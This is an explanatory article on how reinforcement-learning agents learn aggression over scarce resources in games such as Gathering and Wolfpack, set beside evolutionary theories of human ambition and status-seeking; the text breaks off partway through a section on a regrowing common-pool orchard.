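# Emergent competition for scarce resources in multi-agent reinforcement learning

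## Learning agents, shared resources and the sources of human ambition

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several software agents share an environment, usually a simple simulated world, and each learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score called its reward. When the resource that yields reward is scarce, the agents often learn to block, chase, exclude or outharvest their rivals. Researchers call this competition emergent because the agents learn it without being directly rewarded for it. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known early case in which agents that earned points only for picking apples learned to knock each other out of play when apples were scarce.

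Biologists and anthropologists explain human ambition in a similar way. On their account, human ancestors competed for limited food, land, mates and status, and those who competed well left more children, who inherited the inclination to compete. The result is ambition, a lasting desire for power, rank or resources that goes beyond the immediate task or need. The similarity between the two explanations is easy to overstate, and whether AI training creates the pressures described in the human one is disputed. Judging this requires some knowledge of how the agents learn and what the evolutionary account claims.

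### How agents learn side by side

At each step, the agent gets an observation (in a grid-like world, perhaps the squares just ahead of it), chooses an action such as stepping left, and receives a reward, which is often zero. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, now usually a neural network, and training changes this rule. An episode is one run of the game from start to reset. In the apple game, an episode lasted 1,000 steps, after which the map reset and the agents kept only what they had learned.

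An agent learns to maximise a weighted sum of rewards over time, not the next reward alone. The weights come from the discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1. A reward that lies t steps in the future counts for γ^t of its face value, so the long-term payoff to agent i is

V_i = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the agent's rewards at successive steps and E stands for the average over the chances of the game and the agents' own random choices. Leibo and colleagues set γ to 0.99 by default. At that setting a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 0.01. Such an agent has next to no reason to invest in anything that pays off late in the episode, and none at all to invest in the next one.

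The apple-gatherers learned by a standard method, the deep Q-network. Each agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. It goes back over stored experience, and for each remembered move it compares the estimate with what happened: the reward r that came at once, plus the discounted value of the best move a′ open to it in the situation s′ that followed. Then it shifts the estimate part of the way towards that figure:

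Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where η is the size of the shift. Suppose the old estimate was 2, the reward was 1 and the best next move has a value of 3. Experience then points to 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, and with η at 0.1 the estimate rises to about 2.2. Over millions of repetitions the value of a reward seeps back to the moves that prepared the way for it, which is how an agent can come to favour an action that earns nothing itself. To discover such actions in the first place it has to try moves at random. Leibo and colleagues began training with random moves only and brought the share down to one in ten.

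Each apple-gatherer is an independent learner, which means that it treats its rivals as part of the environment and does not reason about what they are learning. Because the rivals learn too, the environment keeps changing, and a policy that once worked can stop working. Leibo and colleagues accept this because they ask which social effects appear when every agent uses a given learning rule, not what each agent ideally ought to do. The learners' independence also matters for the question of ambition. If such an agent starts attacking its neighbour, it does so because attacking has a higher Q-value than the alternatives, without hostility or any theory of the neighbour.

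The amount of conflict to expect depends on the game. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Self-play, which trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, suits these games well because the opponent improves along with the learner. Most settings with a shared resource are instead mixed-interest (general-sum) games, in which all the players can do well or all can do badly. The rules of a zero-sum game require competition, so it is more informative when competition emerges in a mixed-interest game, where the agents could have learned peaceful ways to earn the same reward.

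### Greed, fear and the social dilemma

One class of mixed games has drawn most of the attention. A social dilemma is, roughly, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if everyone does so. The textbook version has two players who each choose once between cooperating and defecting. That gives four payoffs: R, the reward to each when both cooperate; P, the punishment to each when both defect; S, the "sucker" payoff to a player who cooperates with a defector; and T, the temptation, which goes to the defector in that pairing. Leibo and colleagues use a definition with four conditions:

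1. R > P. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats falling victim to a defector.
3. 2R > T + S. Steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. Some reason to defect exists.

Greed is the condition T > R, where a player does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating in return. Fear is the condition P > S, where a player whose partner defects does better by defecting too. Three classic games show the possible combinations, here with payoffs from Leibo and colleagues.

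| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the partner does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two self-interested players end with 1 each when they could have had 3. Chicken resembles two drivers on a collision course. Holding firm is better if the other player swerves, but if both hold firm each gets 0, while a player who gives way to a stubborn opponent gets 1. In the Stag Hunt, cheating a reliable partner earns 3 instead of 4, but a hunter who doubts that the partner will turn up takes the smaller, safer catch. Trust is therefore enough to solve a Stag Hunt but not a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who trusts the partner completely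 still gains by defecting.

*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses "greed" and "fear" strictly for the payoff differences T − R and P − S, respectively, and not for the thoughts or feelings the everyday words suggest. A game can therefore contain greed even when each player consists of a few dozen artificial neurons.

Real conflicts over a resource rarely consist of a single choice. An agent in a simulated orchard wanders, harvests and perhaps fires at others, and its conduct over hundreds of moves is more or less aggressive. Leibo and colleagues therefore define a sequential social dilemma, in which cooperating or defecting is a whole policy. To test a game, the experimenter picks a measure of conduct, such as how often an agent attacks, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither.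 The experimenter then plays the policies against each other for whole episodes and uses the long-term payoffs as R, P, S and T. If these satisfy the conditions above, the game is a sequential social dilemma. Whether a policy counts as cooperative or defecting depends on the experimenter's choice of measure.

### When a resource is worth defending

Animals face a similar calculation, with surviving offspring in place of reward. Some birds defend a wide territory, others only the ground they can reach from the nest. Brown (1964), in *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, explained the difference by competition and what he called economic defendability. He defined competition as having less of a resource than would be ideal for the number of animals that use it. A resource is economically defendable if the gain from holding it exceeds the time, energy, missed opportunities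 and risk of injury involved. Selection should favour aggression only where both conditions are met.

Brandt's cormorant, which nests on cliffs and islands along the Pacific coast of North America, takes all its food from the sea. A bird cannot keep others out of a stretch of sea, so feeding territories do not evolve, however intense the competition for fish. The cormorants fight over the nest and a few feet around it, because good sites are limited and a bird can keep others out of them. A male sage grouse could guard a feeding ground, but food is plentiful in the breeding season, so guarding it would waste effort, and his conspicuous presence would draw predators to the chicks. Males compete for hens instead, on communal display grounds, where the dominant birds obtained 74 percent of 174 observed matings.

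Scarcity alone therefore predicts little about whether animals will defend food. When food is very scarce, an animal would have to patrol too large an area to get enough of it, and when food is everywhere, it gains nothing by driving others away. *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds* predicts that defence peaks at intermediate food abundance and intermediate clump size.

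Brown also argued that aggression can persist where food is not scarce. During outbreaks of the spruce budworm, a caterpillar, some warblers have far more food than they need, yet only birds aggressive enough to hold a patch of suitable woodland breed. As long as aggression has few disadvantages for these birds, selection maintains it simply because they keep the others from breeding. He insisted on weighing the advantages and disadvantages for the individual, because a trait that helps every member of a population equally gives its bearers no advantage over the others and cannot spread.

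In 1978 the anthropologists Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith extended the argument to people, proposing that foragers should defend land where food is dense and predictable. Cashdan (1983), in *Territoriality Among Human Foragers*, checked this against published accounts of four Bushman groups in southern Africa and found the reverse, with the most territorial group living where resources were sparsest and most variable. She proposed that people often control who belongs to the group instead of defending the land's boundary. Hill (1983), in *On Territoriality in Hunter-Gatherers*, objected that membership rules keep out only people who obey them, so a group's rights still depend on its ability to defend an area. His more damaging objection was that nobody had yet measured the costs and benefits of defence for any human group, which is as much a problem for the theory's supporters as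 for Cashdan. He also wrote that the Ache of Paraguay, among whom he had worked for five years, looked to him much like the !Kung, although Cashdan had put the two at opposite extremes.

### Hawks and doves

The harm an individual risks by fighting depends on how many of its neighbours fight back. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought this kind of dependence into evolutionary theory in 1973, and the hawk-dove game is the simplest form of their approach. Two animals compete for a prize that would give the winner V more offspring. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a dove displays but retreats if the other attacks. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get V/2 each. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining V or suffering an injury that reduces their offspring by C, so each can expect (V − C)/2.

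If V is 4 and C is 10, two hawks that meet expect −3 each. When a fraction p of the population are hawks, a hawk earns −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p on average, and a dove earns 2(1 − p). These are equal at p = V/C = 0.4. Hawks do better than doves when their share is below this and worse when it is above, so the population settles at 40 percent hawks. A population of identical animals that each play hawk 40 percent of the time produces the same mix of behavior. The average animal now earns 1.2, compared with 2 in a population of doves.

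Raising the prize makes matters worse. With V at 8 the share of hawks goes to 80 percent and the average payoff drops to 0.8, because injuries eat up more than the added value. And if fighting is cheap, with C at 2 and V back at 4, two hawks expect 1 each while a dove that meets a hawk gets 0, so hawks take over entirely. In terms of the earlier table, costly fights give the payoff order of Chicken and cheap fights that of the Prisoner's Dilemma. (Strictly, both miss the third condition by a hair: two doves waste nothing, so 2R exactly equals T + S.)

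In the model, the animals are strangers of equal strength, but real animals often recognise each other or can judge which is larger. The weaker animal then does better to give way at once, and contests of this kind settle into a ranking.

### Two routes to rank

Rank based on force is common among social mammals, and it benefits those at the top. High-ranking female baboons keep others away from the best feeding sites, and *By Reverence, Not Fear* cites observations in which they ate 30 percent more than low-ranking females. Humans have this kind of rank and seem to have a second kind as well. *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) calls the first dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, and the second prestige, which is deference that people give freely.

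Their explanation of prestige begins with copying. Humans acquire most of their skills from others, so selection favoured learners who could identify and copy the most successful people around them. Copying a difficult skill takes long, close contact, so learners came to offer attention, favours and flattery in exchange for access, and the people most worth copying gained followers without threatening anyone. On this theory, people can compete for rank even when food is plentiful, because the best hunter's time and company are still limited.

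The distinction between prestige and dominance has held up better than the explanation for prestige. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, from 2026, describes the two as distinct and effective ways of gaining status in both industrial and small-scale societies, though it also cites researchers who disagree. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* found both kinds of ranking, but neither was related to knowledge of the task. That fits poorly with the theory that people defer to others in exchange for knowledge. People may defer to a general reputation rather than to knowledge of the particular task.

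### Whether rank left more descendants

A desire for rank can have evolved for its benefits only if rank raised reproduction. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) is the fullest test, pooling 288 statistical associations from 46 studies. It excluded industrial societies to limit the effects of contraception and modern medicine. Some studies measured status by height or strength, and others by hunting skill, wealth or political influence. Measures of reproduction ranged from number of wives to number of surviving children. The overall association was 0.19 (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.31), a real but small effect equivalent to about 4 percent of the variation in reproductive success among men. For male rank and mating success in other primates, the figure was 0.80 on a stretched scale, or about 0.66 as an ordinary correlation.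 The human figure was still only about 0.20 for mating success in societies that allow several wives.

The association between status and reproductive success was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among gardeners with simple tools and 0.18 among farmers with ploughs. It was 0.29 among herders, but that figure is based on only 15 results. Many anthropologists had expected status to count for little until farming made wealth and chiefs possible, because mobile foragers tend to decide by consensus and gang up on would-be bosses. Von Rueden and Jaeggi conclude that selection for status-seeking did not rise substantially with the domestication of plants and animals. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, which covers 90 human populations, likewise found that reproductive inequality hardly varies with the way people get their food, and suggests that norms against polygyny limit it.

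Other evidence is harder to reconcile with these findings. Studies of the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, suggest that a few men fathered a much larger share of children after agriculture spread. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suspect that this reflects men at the very top of the hierarchy, whom an average across ordinary men would miss. Yanomamö warriors had more surviving children than other men, but Waorani warriors, in a similar Amazonian setting, did not. The data are also correlational, and health and vigour may help a man both gain standing and father many children, without one causing the other. Present-day foragers are an uncertain guide to the people among whom the desire would have evolved, because stronger neighbours may have pushed them onto poor land.

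### A behaviour that pays and a desire for its own sake

None of this amounts to ambition yet, because an agent can compete without wanting to be on top. A behaviour serves a reward if it arises because it brings the reward and would fade with further learning if it stopped doing so. A desire held for its own sake continues to guide behaviour after the original benefit is gone. Natural selection favoured the pursuit of rank because it led to more descendants, but people generally want rank for itself, not as a way to have more children. For example, a rich man who is past having children may still scheme for a seat on another board.

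It is harder to tell whether a trained agent seeks power for its own sake or only to get resources. If an aggressive agent kept attacking after the orchard was filled with apples, it might be acting out of something like habit, since it cannot unlearn anything once training has ended. Better evidence would be an agent that pursues power over the others by means it never practised, in a setting where power brings no reward. Some researchers avoid the problem by building the motive in. *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* gives simulated agents a motive for power or for achievement, which changes how they value the payoffs. When the game is Chicken, it is still Chicken for power-motivated agents, and one ends up exploiting the other, whereas most settings of the achievement motive make caution the best choice for both. This shows how a motive affects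 behaviour once it exists, but not whether ordinary training would produce one.

### The pressures the evolutionary account needs

No single work above sets out the conditions for ambition as a list, but their arguments rely on six.

1. A contested resource. Something that matters for survival or reproduction has to be short enough to compete for and concentrated enough to hold. Nest sites on a cliff qualify and fish in the open sea do not.

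2. Gains that carry over and compound. A winner must be able to keep what it has won and use it to win again. Land and herds do this plainly, and *Pathways to social inequality* argues that farming and herding made food denser, more predictable and so easier to monopolise. Material wealth may not be essential, though. *Polygyny without wealth* found that popularity in gift games predicts which men have several wives among the BaYaka, who are foragers without accumulated property. There the thing that builds up may be goodwill.

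3. Rank that others can see and that pays. Strength that nobody knows about wins fights but earns no deference. Among the Tsimane, forager-farmers of the Bolivian Amazon, *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that both dominance and prestige bring men support from allies and deference from competitors, although high-status men do not receive more food than their peers.

4. Winners who leave more descendants. Striving may be common in one generation and still leave no trace in the next unless strivers have more children and pass the inclination on. The evidence supports a modest effect for men. It says much less about women, whose competition for status is less overt and on which researchers have gathered fewer data.

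5. Surroundings so varied that a general drive beats a fixed rule. If standing always came from hunting, selection could have produced a love of hunting and stopped there. In the data of von Rueden and Jaeggi strength, hunting, wealth and influence all served about equally well, and Tsimane men now also gain prestige from skills that help in markets and towns. A desire to excel at whatever the neighbours admire would cover all of these. This is an inference from the pattern, and none of the studies tests it directly.

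6. No early ceiling on the value of having more. A full stomach ends the interest in food. Rank is worth what it is relative to other people's, so there is no amount of it that is enough while rivals keep climbing. Its reproductive value can still level off. Kings and sultans could turn more power into more wives, but in monogamous societies the link between a man's status and his surviving children is about a third weaker, and where returns stop early selection has no reason to favour an appetite that does not.

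## The apple-gathering game: when agents learn to fight

Gathering, a game built by Leibo and colleagues, tests whether competition for a resource is enough to make learning agents fight. Its two agents have no offspring, no status to defend and no possessions that carry over between episodes, so fighting can benefit an agent only by getting it more apples within an episode's 1,000 steps.

### The rules and the two dials

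The agents move around a small grid that contains a patch of apples. An agent earns one point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. At each step an agent can move in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits from the beam tag the rival and remove it from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points from tagging. Firing uses up only one step, and the only benefit of tagging is a period alone with the apples.

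Each agent sees a window of the grid that reaches 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. It sees itself as blue and its rival as red. Its network has two hidden layers of 32 units each. The policy depends only on the current view, so an agent that turns away keeps no record of a rival that has just shot at it. Leibo and colleagues trained the agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

Leibo and colleagues changed two settings between training runs. One was the time an apple takes to grow back, which determines how scarce apples are. The other was the time a tagged agent stays out of the game. They call this removal time the cost of conflict, although it harms the victim and benefits the attacker.

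The measure of aggression was the number of times an agent fired, divided by the time both agents spent in play. Agents trained with scarce apples or long removal times became highly aggressive, while those trained with plentiful apples or short removal times were less so. The difference appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where further training changed the rate of fire, it nearly always raised it.

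### What an attack is worth

An example with invented numbers shows why both settings matter. Suppose 0.1 apples appear per step and one agent can gather at most 0.25 per step. Tagging the rival takes 8 steps, during which the attacker gathers nothing, and removes the rival for 25 steps.

Two agents that share the orchard get 0.05 apples per step each, so an attacker gives up 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 apples during the attack. For the next 25 steps it takes the whole supply instead of half, which brings an extra 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 apples and leaves it 0.85 ahead. If the supply is 0.6 apples per step, there are more apples than both agents can gather at full speed, so the attacker loses 8 × 0.25 = 2 apples and gains nothing. The table below shows the same calculation for other rates of supply.

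| Apples per step | Each agent's share | Cost of attack | Gain from attack | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.25 | +0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.25 | +0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 3.125 | +2.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | −0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |

Attacking brings the largest gain at 0.25, where one agent could just gather the whole harvest alone but two must split it equally. This resembles the prediction that hummingbirds defend food most at intermediate abundance. The two cases differ when food is scarce. A bird that guards an almost empty territory wastes energy it cannot replace, whereas an agent in Gathering never gets hungry or tired. In the illustration, attacking a rival in a nearly bare orchard still brings a small gain, and in the experiment, too, agents fired more when apples were scarcer.

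Removal time matters just as much. If tagging removed the rival for only 5 steps, the attacker at a supply of 0.1 would gain 0.25 apples but give up 0.4, so it would collect more by not attacking, however strongly it sought reward.

### From trained policies to a payoff table

So far the rival has been passive. Whether Gathering is a social dilemma depends on how agents do when both fight, and how a peaceful agent does against an aggressive one.

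In formal terms, a sequential social dilemma is a game M with two sets of policies that do not overlap, Π_C for cooperation and Π_D for defection. M is a Markov game: a set of possible situations, the actions open to each player, a rule (possibly involving chance) that turns the players' joint actions into the next situation, and the reward each player gets. Write V(π, π′) for the long-term payoff to a player that follows policy π against a rival that follows π′, from some starting situation. Then

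R = V(π_C, π_C), P = V(π_D, π_D), S = V(π_C, π_D), T = V(π_D, π_C)

and the social dilemma inequalities must hold from at least one starting situation. Leibo and colleagues wrote the definition for two players. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives a version for any number of players, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) one for players with unequal rewards, each of whom has its own R, P, S and T.

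In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues treated policies learned with plentiful apples and short removal times as cooperators, and those learned with scarce apples and long removal times as defectors. For each combination of apple supply and removal time, they drew policies from both sets and matched them for one episode at a time until the average rewards settled.

Some combinations were not social dilemmas. Most of the others had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with both greed and fear. The greed arises because an agent that removes a peaceful rival has every apple to itself. Leibo and colleagues explain the fear by noting that two aggressive agents typically tag each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets no time alone.

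The invented numbers reproduce this. Over the 33 steps that cover one attack and its aftermath, with apples arriving at 0.1 per step, two peaceful agents collect 1.65 apples each (R). A lone aggressor collects nothing for 8 steps and then 2.5 apples (T), while its victim collects the 0.8 apples that appear during the attack and then sits out (S). If both fight, and we assume that neither gathers during the fight and each wins half the time, each averages 1.25 apples (P). These payoffs follow the Prisoner's Dilemma order, T > R > P > S, but they don't strictly satisfy its other condition, 2R > T + S, because both sides equal 3.3. In Gathering itself, an apple starts to grow back only after an agent collects it, so a lone agent that takes longer to reach each apple lowers T + S, which makes the condition easier to satisfy.

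Three members of the same team helped to uncover a weakness in this method later that year. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained several pairs of agents under conditions identical except for the random numbers, then swapped partners between pairs. In a laser-tag game, where each tag earned a point, the two players' combined reward fell by 34 percent on the easiest map and 72 percent on the hardest. In a gathering game without a beam, it fell by 0.3 percent. Independent learners evidently adapt their fighting to the one rival they trained with, whereas picking apples works next to any agent. The payoff tables for Gathering come from policies drawn from whole sets, so T and P may partly reflect how badly the agents aim at, or dodge, a rival they never trained with. It is hard to say whether this makes fighting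 look better or worse than it is between agents that trained together.

The label "cooperative" may also be too generous, because an agent trained among plentiful apples may collect peacefully only because it never learned to aim. Leibo and colleagues placed policies trained under scarcity in environments with more apples and reported the rewards they earned, but not whether they kept shooting. Counting the shots would have shown whether the aggression persists when apples are less scarce.

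### Patience and practice

An agent that attacks gives up apples now to gain apples later, so the value of an attack depends on the discount factor. With the invented numbers and a supply of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 leaves the loss at about 0.39 apples and reduces the gain from 1.25 to 1.03, for a net gain of about 0.64. With the same orchard and rival, a factor of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.28 and a gain of only 0.20, for a net loss of about 0.085. The attack breaks even at a factor of roughly 0.93.

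Leibo and colleagues found that agents with higher discount factors, which weigh future rewards more heavily, became aggressive more readily. They attribute this to the delayed reward from tagging. The effect vanished where apples were very abundant, because apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them and even the most patient agent gained nothing by removing its rival.

The idea that foresight makes agents more aggressive contradicts a long tradition in the study of cooperation, and recent theory supports the tradition under certain conditions. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed agents that learn in much the same way but play a simpler game, in which a player can give the other a benefit b at a cost c to itself. Their agents see what both players did in the last round. One cooperative strategy, cooperating if both made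 the same choice last time and defecting otherwise, is stable under learning when the discount factor exceeds c/(b − c), which is 0.5 if the benefit is three times the cost. Patient agents cooperate here because the partner's future help is worth more to them than what they save by refusing now.

The two results are compatible. Patient agents give more weight to later rewards, which come from the partner's goodwill in the model of Geng and colleagues and from the rival's absence in Gathering. An agent that cannot remember who shot it cannot return a favour or retaliate. Geng and colleagues also show that patient agents can learn to cooperate without any information about one another if defection damages their shared environment. Apples in Gathering return on a fixed timer whatever the agents do, so agents there cannot learn to cooperate this way either.

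Unlike greater patience, a larger store of experience made agents less aggressive. Leibo and colleagues compared agents that learned from a store of 100,000 recent moves, about 100 episodes, with agents that had a store of a million. They argue that the larger store contains more encounters with the rival's behaviour, which helps agents learn to dodge the beam more than it helps them learn to aim it.

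### Wolfpack and the question of capability

The finding that drew the most attention was that agents with larger networks, meaning more hidden units, fired more. *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a blog post about the experiments by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), reports that they did so at every level of scarcity. The same team found the opposite in a second game, although the first result on its own suggests that more capable agents are more ruthless.

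In Wolfpack, two agents, the wolves, chase a prey animal. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both are close because a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can guard it. The defector here is the wolf that hunts alone. Leibo and colleagues found that raising either the capture radius or the bonus for a joint kill led to more joint captures. To cooperate, the wolves either met first and hunted together, or one found the prey and waited beside it for the other.

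Wolfpack is hard to tell apart from Gathering by its payoffs alone. Matches between trained policies produced Prisoner's Dilemmas in both games, although Wolfpack also produced Chicken and Stag Hunt. Changing the agents revealed a clearer difference between the games.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | more tagging | more lone hunting |
| Larger store of experience | less tagging | less lone hunting |
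| Larger network | more tagging | less lone hunting |

Leibo and colleagues explain the last row by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, peaceful harvesting requires almost no attention to the other agent, while tagging requires an agent to line up with a moving target and hit it twice. A small network can learn to harvest but struggles to aim. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simple, while a joint hunt requires an agent to keep track of its partner as well as the prey. Extra capacity helped agents with the more complicated behaviour, which the rules made fighting in Gathering and teamwork in Wolfpack. A two-by-two payoff table cannot represent this difference because it treats cooperating and defecting as equally easy.

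If this explanation is right, making a joint task harder should erode cooperation even when the payoffs stay the same. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing this. Two agents moved on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. Catching the stag together earned each agent 25 points, a plant earned 2, and an agent that met the stag alone lost a point. The rewards strongly favoured hunting together. Yasir and colleagues created eight versions of the game by fixing or randomising the agents' starting places, the stag's starting place and the stag's movement.

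When the stag moved towards the nearest agent, the agents learned strategies that included hunting together. When it wandered at random, they settled almost entirely for plants in three of the four versions, earning about 4 points between them when a successful hunt would have earned 50. Yasir and colleagues used a different learning method and trained for about 4 million steps, a tenth as long as Leibo and colleagues, so some of these pairs might have learned to hunt together with longer training. Even so, the agents failed to cooperate despite a large incentive because cooperating was difficult, as the account of Wolfpack implies.

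Work with language models has reopened the question of whether greater capacity leads to conflict or cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that groups cooperated less when they contained more reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Within mixed groups the reasoning model earned more than its partners by exploiting their contributions, but groups with more reasoning models earned less overall. Difficulty of execution cannot be the reason, because contributing to a shared pot and keeping the money are equally easy. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports that agents sharing a scarce resource overload it more when they run on diverse models and learn individually by reinforcement, though the formation of tribes among them reduces the danger. These agents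 had nothing like the beam in Gathering, so overloading the resource did not involve attacking a rival. Gathering and Wolfpack do rule out a general law by which greater capacity always produces conflict or always produces cooperation.

### What the critics got right

The press took the result as a warning. Fortune (2017) wrote that it raised concerns about a future driven by AI. Other commentators saw no reason for concern or even surprise. Loukides (2017) argued in *Artificial intelligence* that the experiment revealed "nothing at all", since agents that can fire a laser will do so if it helps them win, and he recommended not giving them guns.

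*Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a post from REINS, a research project on responsible intelligent systems, made the related point that cooperation depends on the game, and that the agents were optimising a function and had not acquired compassion or morality. The post also called it fairly obvious why larger networks led to more cooperation in one game and less in the other, but it mixed up the two games.

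That slip suggests that only part of the result was obvious. A reader of the rules could have guessed that agents would shoot each other over scarce apples, as the arithmetic above suggests. The direction of the network size effect is harder to guess because it depends on details such as how many hits a tag requires. But the critics are right about motive, since the agents' Q-values are enough to explain the shooting. Loukides is also right that the designers supplied the weapon, and the agents discovered only when to use it.

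Beam use is an imperfect measure even of aggression, because it counts shots whether or not they hit anything or had a target. By the end of training an agent still made one move in ten at random, so chance alone would make it fire on about one step in 80. A more serious problem is that scarcity leaves an agent with many steps on which there is no apple to collect, and it loses almost nothing by firing on them. Some of the rise in beam use under scarcity could therefore come from idle time rather than a greater benefit of removing the rival. Counting successful tags, or the apples gained after each one, would help separate the two explanations. The effect of the removal time is harder to explain as idleness, so it is better evidence that the agents fired to get time alone with the apples.

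The behaviour of a single pair may also differ from the average over many pairs. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025) describes two deep Q-network agents that started from symmetric positions and had to avoid a collision. One learned to always go straight for its target, and the other to always make way at a small penalty. If a pair in Gathering split into aggressor and victim in a similar way, averaging their rates of fire would make both look moderately aggressive. The split would also matter for any comparison with human rank, since such a stable pair resembles a dominance relation that neither agent set out to establish.

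### Bigger populations and looser copies

Gathering had only two agents, but later researchers built related games with hundreds. In the gathering game of *MAgent* (2017), a platform for training large populations, agents learned to rush for the food first, but tried to kill each other when they came close. *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) varied the number of competitors instead of the food supply. With 225 agents, no agent killed another. With 630, agents near the food rushed in to eat, while those that could see no food formed groups and attacked others. This looks like the scarcity effect on a larger scale, but it is weaker evidence than Gathering because the rules rewarded some of the violence directly. An agent earned 5 points for food and 1 point for attacking as part of a group, though killing carried a small penalty.

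A further experiment on the MAgent game suggests that whether agents fight depends on how they learn as well as on scarcity. *SEA* (2023) put 495 agents among 1,847 pieces of food. Agents that learned independently, as in Gathering, either killed others to monopolise the food or became passive and did not compete for it. After 100 steps, agents trained by one such method were killing each other over the food at the centre of the map. By then, agents that shared information during training were harvesting the centre together, while others at the edges collected the food scattered in the corners.

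None of these exactly repeats the 2017 experiment, and the name Gathering no longer always refers to the same game. In the version used in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, which creates a different dilemma. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) keeps the timer and the two-hit beam, but its players are programs written by a language model. Several games with different rules support the basic finding that independent learners become violent when resources are scarce. The more detailed results on patience and network size in Gathering rest mainly on the original experiment.

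### Habit and the end of the episode

Leibo and colleagues claim to model only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit" and not by conscious deliberation, a restriction that the press coverage missed. They draw this limit because deep Q-learning belongs to a family of methods that many researchers regard as the leading theory of how animals form habits. The networks repeat actions that earned rewards when the agents saw similar views, and do not plan.

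In the blog post, Leibo and colleagues instead say the trained agents can be thought of as an approximation to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory. The two descriptions agree as long as conditions stay as they were in training, because a well-practised habit and a correct calculation lead to the same action. They predict different behaviour when the orchard suddenly fills with apples, because only the rational actor would put the beam away at once. Human ambition involves both habit and deliberation, including plans that run for decades and rivalries with people one has never met, and the agents in Gathering can form neither such plans nor such rivalries.

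Aggression wins an agent more apples in Gathering, but the reset also prevents it from turning them into power over its rival. An agent that has spent 900 steps alone among the apples starts the next episode level with the rival it kept out. Its harvest does not strengthen its beam, and its past victories do not make the rival give way sooner, because each network acts only on what it sees.

The agents also cannot harm the orchard. The apples grow back on schedule no matter how many are picked, so an agent can leave less for a rival only by reaching the apples first or shooting the rival. In a fishery or a pasture, by contrast, taking too much today reduces what everyone, including those who took too much, can take tomorrow.

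## The regrowing orchard: overharvesting, territory and inequality

Common-pool resources, such as fisheries, pastures and groundwater, are hard to keep people out of, and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) turned Gathering's apple orchard into such a resource, with twelve agents instead of two and apples that grow back only near other apples. As in Gathering, the agents are independent deep Q-networks with a discount factor of 0.99, rewarded only for collecting apples. A single hit from the beam removes an agent from the game for 25 steps.

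### How the apples grow back

At each step an empty site may grow a new apple, and the chance depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | for ever |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

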